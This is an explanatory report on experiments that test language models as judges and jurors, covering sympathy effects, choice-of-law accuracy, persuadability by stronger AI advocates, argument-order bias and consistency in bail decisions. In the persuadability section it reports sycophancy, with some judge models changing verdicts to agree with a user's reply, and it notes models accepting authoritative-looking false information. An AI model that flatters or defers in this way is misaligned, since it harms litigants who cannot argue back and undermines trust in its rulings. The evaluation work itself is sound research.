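Sympathy for a party can influence human judges even when the law gives it no weight. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) studied whether judges follow the law or their feelings, and a Volokh Conspiracy blog post on this research, *Emotional Influences on Judges*, reports that sympathy and other emotions affect their decisions. Language models seem less susceptible. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave models two cases that US federal judges had already decided in experiments. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 favored the sympathetic party, while the judges did in one of the two experiments.

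### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published the first experiment in 2016, using a real appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent or conflicted with it. Bownds (2017), in *Decision-making*, gives the number of judges as 32, but it is 31 in the later comparison with GPT-4o.

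The test varies both the defendant's portrayal, which is legally irrelevant, and the precedent, which is material, so a judge could not pass simply by upholding every conviction.

The federal judges responded to the defendant's portrayal, while the precedent had no detectable effect on them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in the same experiment. GPT-4o worked from the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. It might have recognised the case, which was real.

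The precedent was weak, according to Bownds. A judge may have good reason to give a weak precedent little weight, so GPT-4o's strong response to it was not clearly better than the judges' indifference. The sympathy result is easier to interpret because the defendant's character had no bearing on the appeal.

The human result is imprecise, however, because only about 16 judges read each portrayal. The standard error of the difference between the two groups can be as large as 18 percentage points, so the rates at which they upheld the decision would have to differ by about 35 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Any difference that a study this small detects will tend to exaggerate the true effect.

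Posner and Saran also tried two prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but neither worked. One asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and the other told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

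GPT-4o may have been right to dismiss sympathy as an adjudicator, but it was wrong as a predictor, because the defendant's portrayal did influence the judges whose decisions it was meant to predict. Posner suggested a reason in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out other influences on a judge. He also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what drove its decision. GPT-4o's written dismissal of sympathy is therefore weaker evidence that it was not swayed than the fact that its decisions did not change with the portrayal.

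### Which state's law governs a car accident?

In the second experiment, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a fictitious car accident. The judges had to imagine that they sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota.

Wyoming follows a fixed rule, so the correct choice there is the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a more open standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the later AI study, explains that Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived.

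| Court sits in | Accident in Kansas, parties live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Each of these four versions came in two forms, one with a sympathetic plaintiff and one with a sympathetic defendant. Which party is sympathetic does not affect the correct answer.

The judges followed the law in 32 of 61 cases (52%), about the same rate as tossing a coin. But several consistent habits would also produce a score of 50%, so the overall score doesn't show which of them, if any, the judges had. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. A judge who always chose Kansas law would be right in two of the four versions.

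The original researchers looked at the separate versions. According to their summary, reported by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a post on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead. Judges also leaned towards the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard. In a 2019 draft, Klerman and Spamann describe this as a tendency to choose the law that would fully compensate an injured person. They found no evidence that judges favored whichever party the file made more sympathetic.

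Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with language models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Computertrends, a Czech technology magazine, gives the results.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The correct answer never depends on which party is sympathetic. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly every time, so they cannot have been favoring the sympathetic party in this case. The overall score isn't enough to tell whether sympathy contributed to the other models' mistakes. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored exactly what a model would score by applying Wyoming's rule in both states, though random guessing could also produce that score.

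GPT-5's perfect score is also weak evidence that it resists sympathy, because it may have found the choice-of-law question easy. Sympathy may matter only when the legal arguments are nearly balanced, much as the random paraphrases of human-rights cases flipped only predictions that had started close to 50%. A model could pass this test and still favor the more likeable party in a close appeal.

The result for judges is even less certain. With about 30 judges in each sympathy condition, the 95% interval extends about 25 percentage points on either side of the measured effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias. Sympathy might even have a similar moderate effect on judges in both kinds of case, which the first experiment happened to detect and the second happened to miss.

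### Should a judge ignore sympathy?

Posner and Saran argue that human judges are better than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o followed the law more closely. In a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. Their evidence that GPT-4o judged less well than the professionals is that it resembled the students. Posner asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", and he and Saran reason that GPT-4o must be worse than federal judges unless students are better than them.

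The comparison with students supports the argument only weakly, because law students differ from judges in more ways than having less wisdom. For instance, they have been practising how to apply rules to invented facts, which these experiments require. The same reasoning applied to the second experiment would make GPT-4.1, which scored 50%, a better judge than GPT-5, because its score is closer to the federal judges' score. It is more likely that GPT-4.1 got the law wrong.

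Posner and Saran also suggest that some of the judges' departures from the law in the car-accident case were deliberate. South Dakota's standard leaves a judge some discretion, so a ruling that looks like an error may be an attempt to avoid an unjust result. But many of the judges there seem to have applied the older rule about the place of the accident, which looks more like habit or a misreading. Posner said in his lecture that the judges sometimes made factual or legal errors. The preference for full compensation is closer to a sense of justice, but judges also showed it under Wyoming's rule, which gave them no discretion to act on it.

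People disagree partly because they use "sympathy" to mean two different things. One is liking a person. The war-crimes experiment varied how likeable the defendant seemed, and few people would defend a judge who upheld or overturned a conviction on that basis. The other is concern that a rule will treat someone unfairly in the circumstances. Many legal systems allow for this concern through open standards, sentencing discretion and principles of equity.

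Suppose Daniel Reed sold the stolen laptop to pay for his daughter's medical treatment. Like a small rise in the laptop's price, that fact makes no difference to the verdict but may legitimately affect the sentence. An AI judge that ignored his motive altogether might therefore get the sentence wrong.

Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge and one of two commentators on Posner and Saran's study, describes how a judge may also respond to sympathy without changing the ruling. Bankruptcy judges have some limited power to "do equity", but when the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it". She may then add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the appeals court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers in advance that they may lose and suggests that they settle. An experiment that records only who won would miss these responses, in both judges and models.

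*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides more direct evidence of rigidity. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total. In each short case, the legal rule conflicted with the just result. People balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just.

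These results also count against the claim in the summary that Claude drafted that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, since the same model dropped the rules when told to. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, telling the models to consider sympathy, or asking them to predict what judges would do, also made them somewhat less formalistic. Posner and Saran had little success with similar prompts, perhaps because a small change is hard to see in a single case. If one sentence in the instructions decides whether law or justice prevails, whoever writes the instructions makes a choice that judges would otherwise make case by case.

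Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that one of these models, GPT-4o, was unstable when they re-ran American appeals. The two findings are compatible because the variation among people comes from many individuals with different views, while the variation in a model comes from repeated runs of one system. GPT-4o can give inconsistent answers on a finely balanced appeal and still produce a narrower range of answers than a hundred judges would.

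When the law leaves a choice open, formalism doesn't settle it, and different models choose differently. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a test in which five models advised someone on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity came up and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. The models were advising a party, not judging a dispute, but a court that chose between them might also be choosing between attitudes to contracts.

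According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes waive their contractual rights or share a loss when the other party is in real difficulty. In an experiment, GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. This is a stronger sign of rigidity than its decisions in the war-crimes appeal, because the law allows a party to be generous.

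### Language models as mock jurors

Jurors decide facts, not law, so a model has fewer rules to rely on. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment about a sexual assault, with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the human participants. The researchers collected 32 responses from each model for each of 24 versions of the case, 2,304 in all. Two of the factors they varied were the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the event and the report (5, 20 or 35 years).

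Further allegations made the models rate the defendant as more likely to be guilty, as they had with people. A shorter delay also raised the models' ratings of guilt, but the delay had little effect on people. Statistical analysis suggested that the delay affected the models' ratings partly by changing their estimates of how well the accuser would remember.

Neither factor is a clean invariance test, because each may be relevant to the verdict. Courts often restrict evidence of other alleged offences because it may prejudice jurors, but several independent accusations can also be real evidence. A long delay may weaken a memory, although Sun and colleagues cite research that traumatic memories hold up well. A tester would have to settle whether delay weakens these memories before calling the models' reaction to it a bias. The models do react differently from the human jurors, so a lawyer who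 used them to rehearse a case could overestimate how much a delay would matter.

The models also gave the defendant a higher average probability of guilt than people did, about 64% compared with 59%, but convicted in only 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people. The models may have applied the criminal standard of proof more strictly, since a juror who is 64% sure should acquit. If so, this is the same formalism that Posner and Saran found, and here it would protect the defendant.

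Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested instead whether models could predict individual people's judgments. Hundreds of people rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each of four pieces of evidence incriminated a defendant. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then received each participant's profile and had to answer as that person would. GPT-4.1's ratings were wrong by an average of 2.52 points, Gemini's by 2.93 and Claude's by 3.36. Ignoring the profiles and always giving the average rating of the person's group would have beaten all three models, with an average error of 2.03 points.

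Claude's ratings were also 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini's were 0.81 too high, a gap of about 3 points on the same evidence. That is about twice the effect of evidence order on GPT-4o's guilt ratings in the Polish cases. Harrington and Stillwell got better results by training an openly available model on the human ratings. This could help lawyers predict what a jury will do, but an AI adjudicator trained the same way might learn jurors' prejudices along with their good sense.

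### What a few scenarios can support

Posner and Saran's two experiments contain many model decisions but only two disputes, and running the same dispute more often doesn't reveal how a model would decide others. Suppose the true effect of sympathy varies between cases with a standard deviation of $\tau$. A tester takes $m$ cases and runs the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions of each $n$ times. If the model favors a party about half the time, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

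$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{1}{2n}\right)}.$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term. If $\tau$ is 10 percentage points, running each version of one case 1,000 times gives a standard error of about 10 points. Running each version of 20 cases 50 times uses the same total number of runs and reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

There is good evidence that a likeable party did not sway GPT-4o in one war-crimes appeal, or GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on one choice-of-law question. Katz and Zamir's six experiments make it more plausible that models told to follow the law will generally give little weight to appeals to fairness. It is much less certain how a recent model would treat a likeable party in a close case about, say, child custody or self-defence.

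The two experiments also do not measure the effect of emotive language. They changed the information about a party in the judge's file, but a lawyer can also try to create sympathy or hostility without adding a fact. For example, where a neutral summary says that Reed took a laptop from the stockroom, a prosecutor might write that he "betrayed his employer's trust". A test of emotive language should not use "crept out with the laptop", because that phrase adds the suggestion that Reed was trying not to be seen.

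A tester could separate the effect of a sympathetic fact from the effect of wording by writing four versions of each file, with and without the fact and in neutral or hostile wording. The test should include cases in which the model's verdict on the neutral file already varies between runs, because those are the cases where sympathy could change the verdict. These borderline cases would overstate the effect on an ordinary docket, so the tester should report their results separately.

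## Does the better advocate win before an AI judge when the facts are the same?

The better advocate usually wins. Suttle and Lillis had AI models argue both sides of 15 real appeals before AI judges. With the facts and the law held fixed, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. (The paper's text gives 71% as the top figure, but the highest score in its results corresponds to 70%.) They call this dependence on who argues a side *persuadability*. Persuadability is harder to assess than a reaction to a party's name, because a good argument can be a proper reason to decide a case differently.

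### Fifteen appeals, four advocates, twenty judges

Suttle and Lillis took five split decisions each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all summarised by o1 as described earlier. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. The researchers chose these models because preliminary trials suggested that some were much more persuasive than others.

Each advocate had up to 300 words to make the strongest honest case for one party. For each side of each appeal, it wrote five arguments after reading only the facts and the legal question, then five more after also reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. This produced 1,200 arguments.

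The judges were 20 model set-ups in ten pairs. The two in each pair differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. In each trial, a program picked an appeal at random and drew one argument for each party, from two different advocates. It put the arguments in random order and sent the same prompt to all 20 judges, which had to reason step by step and name the winner. The researchers collected about 24,000 verdicts and discarded 35 that named no clear winner.

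### Separating the advocate from the merits

An advocate that wins 80% of its cases may argue well, or it may have been given the stronger side more often. Randomly assigning sides removes the second explanation, because each advocate then gets the stronger side about as often as its opponent does.

Suppose advocates A and B argue one appeal 200 times, and each represents the claimant in 100 of them. The claimant wins 90 times when A represents it and 60 times when B does. A therefore wins 90 cases for the claimant and 40 for the defendant, 130 in all, and B wins the other 70. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins and $n$ is the number of trials, the judge's *pairwise persuadability* is

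$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n},$$

which here is 60/400, or 0.15. The score is the distance from an even split, so A won 65% of the time. A judge that found for the claimant in 75% of cases whoever represented it would score 0, because A and B would win 100 cases each. If A had always represented the claimant, the same judge would have given A 75% of the wins, and A would have looked persuasive without persuading anyone.

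Doubling the persuadability score gives the average change in a party's chance of winning when the two advocates swap sides. In the example, the claimant's chance falls from 90% to 60%, so at least 30% of verdicts would flip. The doubled score is therefore a lower bound on the flip rate.

*Population persuadability* combines all the pairs of advocates. If $n_{pop}$ is the total number of trials,

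$$p_{pop} = \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} |m_1 - m_2|}{2\,n_{pop}}.$$

Suppose a third advocate, C, loses to A by 60 to 40 and ties with B at 50 each. The differences in wins are 60, 20 and 0 over 400 trials, which gives a score of 0.10. Across all 400 trials, the stronger advocate in each pair won 60% of the time.

Even a judge that ignored the advocates would nearly always score above 0, because some advocate would win more often by luck. Each judge heard about 100 trials per pair in each version of the experiment, so chance alone would produce a score of about 0.04. The lowest score in the study was 0.08.

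The scores also depend on the choice of advocates. If all four were equally able, any judge would look unpersuadable. "Stronger" means only that an advocate won more often before that judge, so the finding is how much more often the stronger advocates won.

### How often the stronger advocate won

All 20 set-ups were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The table shows eight of them judging arguments that were written without the summary of the real lawyers' points.

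| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, average of all pairs | Wins in the most unequal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, not reasoning | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 67% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% |
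| GPT-5 Nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% |

The most unequal pair was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. With DeepSeek as the judge, a party represented by GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o would win about 90% of the time, and about 10% of the time if the advocates switched sides. The last column is a little inflated because it shows the widest of six gaps. A judge that ignored the advocates would reach about 58% there by chance, so GPT-5 Nano's 63% is not far above that.

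Larger models from the three big American companies were mostly less persuadable than smaller ones from the same company, but among the Qwen models, the 8-billion-parameter version was less persuadable than the 32-billion one. More reasoning made the largest closed models less persuadable in five of six comparisons, but tended to make smaller and open models more persuadable. Only one of the differences between reasoning levels was significant, so the study offers little evidence that a court could make an AI judge less persuadable by choosing a model that reasons for longer.

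### Why a low score can be a bad sign

A judge that decided at random would score about as low as a judge with firm, well-founded views. To tell them apart, Suttle and Lillis ran a second experiment with only one advocate. Each judge first decided an appeal from the facts and the legal question alone. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, either in a new prompt or as a reply to its first answer.

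| Judge | Changed its verdict, new prompt | Changed its verdict, reply to its first answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 82% | 63% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, not reasoning | 76% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
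| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |

GPT-5 Nano and Mistral Small seemed hard to persuade when two advocates competed, but a single argument usually changed their decisions. Both competing arguments probably swayed them, and they had trouble telling which was better. GPT-5 Nano also consistently favored one party in only six to eight of the 15 appeals, compared with 12 or 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning. The large closed models mostly kept to their own view in the new prompt, so their lower scores are better evidence of independence.

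Claude Sonnet was five times as likely to change its verdict when the argument came as a reply to its own answer, and all four Claude set-ups showed this pattern. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to *sycophancy*, in which models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user. Models that simulate the questions of US Supreme Court justices have a similar weakness. In *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time when advocates deliberately broke courtroom decorum. When an advocate began arguing the opponent's side, the simulators detected it less than 10% of the time.

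Hearing from two advocates may protect an AI judge from this kind of flattery, because there is no single user to agree with. The protection disappears if only one party submits an argument. A small model could then rule for that party, and a litigant who cannot afford a lawyer is more likely to be the one who submits nothing.

### Swapping the order of the parties

Suttle and Lillis re-ran the roughly 230 trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The order of two written arguments, unlike the order of events in a case file, gives no information about the dispute. The verdict still changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

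Some judges consistently favored one position in the listing order. Mistral Small chose the party listed first only 35% of the time. Five set-ups significantly favored the second party and two the first. Suttle and Lillis also count a Gemini model as having a preference, but their figures don't show one. With the other judges, a swap helped the first party about as often as the second.

Part of the change could be run-to-run variation. To check, the researchers recorded how often each judge gave its usual answer when it decided the appeals without arguments, and concluded that order mattered more than randomness in almost every case. But that rate is not directly comparable with the rate of change. A judge that gives its usual answer in 92% of runs will disagree with itself in 8% to 15% of pairs of runs, depending on how the exceptions are spread over the cases. The last column below gives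 the converted figures.

| Judge | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Estimated disagreement between two runs without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28% to 40% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 3% to 6% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 17% | 7% to 13% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, not reasoning | 16% | 8% to 15% |
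| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 8% to 15% |

The order of the arguments clearly affected Claude Sonnet and the two small models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the changes were no more frequent than randomness would produce, and for DeepSeek the evidence of an effect is weak. The comparison with randomness is imperfect because the baseline re-runs left out the arguments, and two good arguments might make a judge less certain than the bare facts do.

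GPT-5 Nano changed its verdict slightly more often than a coin toss would have. It chose the first party about half the time overall, so it seems to have favored the first position in some cases and the second in others.

### What made an argument persuasive

An advocate can win by raising a point the judge had not considered, or by making the same points in better prose. If new points explain the results, giving every advocate the real lawyers' arguments should help the weaker ones most and narrow the gaps. Persuadability fell slightly in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but no single fall was significant. With DeepSeek as judge, the most unequal pair remained at about 90 to 10.

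A more direct test had each advocate argue against a copy of itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups (two advocates before four judges), with 51% to 68% of the wins. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did. Legal content therefore had some effect, but much less than the choice of advocate. The remaining difference between advocates was not necessarily due to rhetoric, since a short summary cannot supply everything a stronger model knows about the law.

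Suttle and Lillis also compared American and Irish appeals. Models probably know more American law than Irish law, and Suttle and Lillis reasoned that if AI judges were more persuadable on the American appeals, they must be responding to legal substance. Persuadability was higher on the American appeals in 34 of 40 comparisons. For Claude Sonnet with more reasoning, it was 0.197 on the American appeals and 0.068 on the Irish ones.

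With only five appeals from each country, the difference may reflect the choice of cases, because advocates have less room to persuade when one side is clearly stronger. The smaller samples also raise the score expected from a judge that ignored the advocates to about 0.07, which is what Claude Sonnet scored on the Irish appeals.

The researchers also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. Across 180 pairs, the graduates agreed on 100. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance,

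$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, here 0.56, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, about 0.5. The result was 0.116, and perfect agreement would be 1. Both graduates put GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The models may therefore respond to features that lawyers do not value, but two graduates who could hardly agree with each other are a weak standard to measure them against.

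All four Qwen judge set-ups favored the advocate that made more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups favored the one that made fewer. The variety of arguments had little effect.

Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did best, and those that relied mainly on its purpose did worst, with odds of winning about 35% lower. Lawyers often turn to purpose when the text is against them, so these submissions may have done worse only because their cases were weaker. But all four advocates argued the same sides of the same appeals, and GPT-5.1 relied mainly on purpose in 36% of submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the others. Its choice of arguments may explain some of its success. However, Claude Sonnet classified the arguments, and in a sample checked by people it identified the main type correctly only half the time.

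### Is persuadability a failure of invariance?

Changing the advocate is not, strictly speaking, an invariance test, because such a test requires a legally irrelevant edit and a court has a duty to consider the parties' arguments. The principle *audi alteram partem* (hear the other side) would be pointless if nothing a party said could affect the outcome. Judges in the three countries also rely heavily on the parties to find the relevant points, so a judge who hears a point from GPT-5.1 that GPT-4o missed has a reason to rule differently. These are hard cases on which real judges split, so neither verdict is plainly wrong.

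A party's chance of winning moved by an average of 16 to 40 points depending on its advocate, even though the facts and the law stayed the same. Two people with the same claim could get different results because one could pay for a better lawyer or a newer model. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle says that the answers are unstable and that "those with the resources to engage the best advocates" have an advantage. He and Lillis regard how persuadable a judge should be as a political question and do not claim to know the answer. The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* reports that they want developers to measure and disclose persuadability whenever anyone evaluates a legal decision tool.

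The objection is strongest when the more persuasive argument adds no legal information. A tester could have a lawyer rewrite an argument in plainer or more polished prose without changing its points, then check whether the verdict changes. This would be an ordinary invariance test, since the edit is legally irrelevant. Changing the formatting is a cruder edit of the same kind, and *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal language models were sensitive to superficial formatting cues. They also accepted false information that looked authoritative, and larger models were more prone to this. Suttle and Lillis told their advocates to be honest, so their results do not show how the judges would react to an invented precedent. Courts already have to deal with invented precedents, and Suttle cites a database of 1,598 cases in which lawyers or litigants filed AI-drafted submissions with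 made-up sources.

Easy cases would provide another check. If Daniel Reed is guilty of stealing the $1,100 laptop, a judge that GPT-5.1 persuaded to treat the felony as a misdemeanour would be making an error, whether or not persuasion should matter in contested appeals. Suttle and Lillis expect competent judges to answer easy questions correctly whatever the parties argue, but they tested only hard ones.

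### Are human judges any harder to persuade?

Nobody has given the same appeals and arguments to human judges. The closest evidence, from studies of how much a lawyer affects real outcomes, is mixed.

Philadelphia courts randomly assigned one in five poor murder defendants to public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that the public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19% and the probability of a life sentence by 62%. Because assignment was random, neither group of lawyers had the easier clients, so the difference in outcomes can be attributed to the lawyers, as in the AI experiment.

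Differences between individual lawyers were smaller in a Texas county that assigned them to misdemeanour cases by rotation. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, report that replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points. The benefit came mostly in legally ambiguous cases, which fits the idea that advocacy matters most when the merits are close. But the better lawyers' advantage seems to have come from work before trial, such as dealing with prosecutors, so the result is weak evidence of how judges respond to competing arguments.

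Studies of the higher courts come closer to the task but lack random assignment. In *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006) found that the justices' votes correlated strongly with the grades Justice Harry Blackmun gave the lawyers' oral arguments, though a lawyer with a better case may find it easier to argue well. Barristers with better professional rankings had no significant advantage in English and Welsh tax cases from 1996 to 2010, according to *Lawyer rankings either do not matter for litigation outcomes or are redundant*. A real advantage could have gone undetected only if the better-ranked barristers took much harder cases.

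Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems now persuade people better than professional canvassers and champion debaters do. A human judge reading submissions drafted by GPT-5.1 might therefore be at least as easily swayed as an AI judge. Testing this would not require an enormous experiment. If an AI judge sided with the stronger advocate 70% of the time and human judges did so 60% of the time, about 170 human rulings would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 61 federal judges who decided the car-accident case could have supplied that many by ruling on three short appeals each, although the number needed would be somewhat higher because rulings by the same judge, or on the same appeal, are not fully independent.

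## Does a worse criminal record ever lead an AI to a more lenient decision?

It sometimes does, though this was rare in a 2023 experiment on bail decisions. Fluri and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether 1,560 real defendants should get bail, then altered the defendants' criminal records and asked again. For 78 of the defendants (5%), at least one alteration resulted in the worse record getting the more lenient answer. In 10 of those cases, the answer switched between yes and no. In the other 68, one of the two answers was "undecided".

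The experiment was an *ordering check*, a monotonicity test on pairs of defendants who differ only in their criminal records. The defendant with the worse record should not receive a more lenient decision. In some pairs neither record is plainly worse, such as three convictions for shoplifting and one for robbery. Fluri and colleagues therefore call the ordering partial, and testers leave such pairs out.

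### Ten altered records for each defendant

The records came from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica collected them to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. GPT-3.5-turbo received seven facts about each person: sex, age, the charge, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges.

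For each defendant, the researchers made five milder and five worse versions of the case. In each version, they made small changes to one or two items picked at random from the charge, the prior crimes and the two juvenile counts. For milder versions, they removed offences or reduced a felony charge to a misdemeanour, and for worse versions they did the reverse. Sex and age stayed the same.

The prompt cast the model as a legal assistant to a judge and asked, "Do you think this person should be released on bail?" It told the model to weigh several factors first and then to answer either yes or no on the last line. The model sometimes remained undecided or left the matter to the judge anyway, and the researchers scored this as a third answer between the other two. If $s$ is the severity of an answer (0 for yes, 1 for undecided, 2 for no) and $x \preceq x'$ means that $x'$ is the same defendant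 with a worse record, the rule is

$$x \preceq x' \implies s(f(x)) \le s(f(x')).$$

The researchers compared each altered version only with the original. These comparisons could miss violations only among the five milder versions or among the five worse ones. If a milder version gets an answer no harsher than the original's, and a worse version gets one no more lenient, then the milder version's answer can't be harsher than the worse version's.

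| Temperature | Defendants with a violation | Yes became no | No became yes | Involved an undecided answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (5.0%) | 7 | 3 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 21 (1.3%) | 1 | 1 | 19 |

At temperature 0, the model refused bail to three defendants whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse. Fluri and colleagues argue that even one such case would be unacceptable in a real court.

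Their main text describes all 78 cases as refusals that changed when the record got worse, but in seven of them a yes became a no. In those seven, the model presumably released the original defendant and refused a version with a milder record. The wording of the question may explain some of these cases. American judges can release people without payment, on a promise to return to court. A model that thought a defendant deserved this might answer "no" to release "on bail" because it favored the more lenient option. The reasoning the model wrote before each answer would show whether this happened.

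The undecided answers are a less serious failure, because the judge would then have to decide without a recommendation. But a "no" is probably worse for a defendant than no recommendation, and in some of these cases the person with the shorter record got the "no" while the person with the longer record got an undecided answer.

### Five percent of defendants, not of comparisons

The 78 defendants each had a violation in at least one of ten altered versions. The experiment made 15,600 comparisons, so if each defendant had only one violation, the rate per comparison was 0.5%.

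The rate per defendant also depends on how many versions the tester makes, just as the share of unstable American appeals depended on the number of repeats. Only five comparisons per defendant can produce a violation, those with the five worse versions if the original answer was "no", since no answer is harsher, and those with the five milder versions if it was "yes". If each of these independently had a probability $q$ of failing, the share of defendants with a violation would be $1-(1-q)^5$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 1%. With twice as many versions, the same model would have violations for nearly 10% of defendants.

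Comparing several versions of each defendant also raises the chance of a violation from a random slip. Suppose the model would normally give the same answer for all 11 versions of a defendant, but gives the opposite answer at random once in a thousand times. A slip on the original or on any of the five versions that count would produce a violation. About 6 defendants in 1,000 would then have a violation, or about 9 of the 1,560, nearly as many as the 10 in the experiment. Run-to-run variation this small would be enough to produce the outright reversals, so they are little evidence that longer records made GPT-3.5-turbo more lenient.

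In the forecasting part of the same study, Fluri and colleagues asked the models each question four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the serious violations. That figure may not hold for bail decisions, because forecasting questions are harder and the models answered them much less consistently.

The higher temperature produced fewer violations, which is odd because more randomness should normally produce more. The model may have given fewer undecided answers at 0.5. Alternatively, the researchers may have removed many random slips by combining several runs, as they did in the forecasting experiments, where they took the median.

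### Why there were so few violations

Fluri and colleagues attribute the low number to the prompt containing only seven facts. With so few, a model can follow a simple rule, such as refusing bail above some number of prior crimes, which is mostly consistent even if it is bad law. The same model did far worse at forecasting quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the world record for the 100 metres, seriously violating monotonicity on 42% of those questions.

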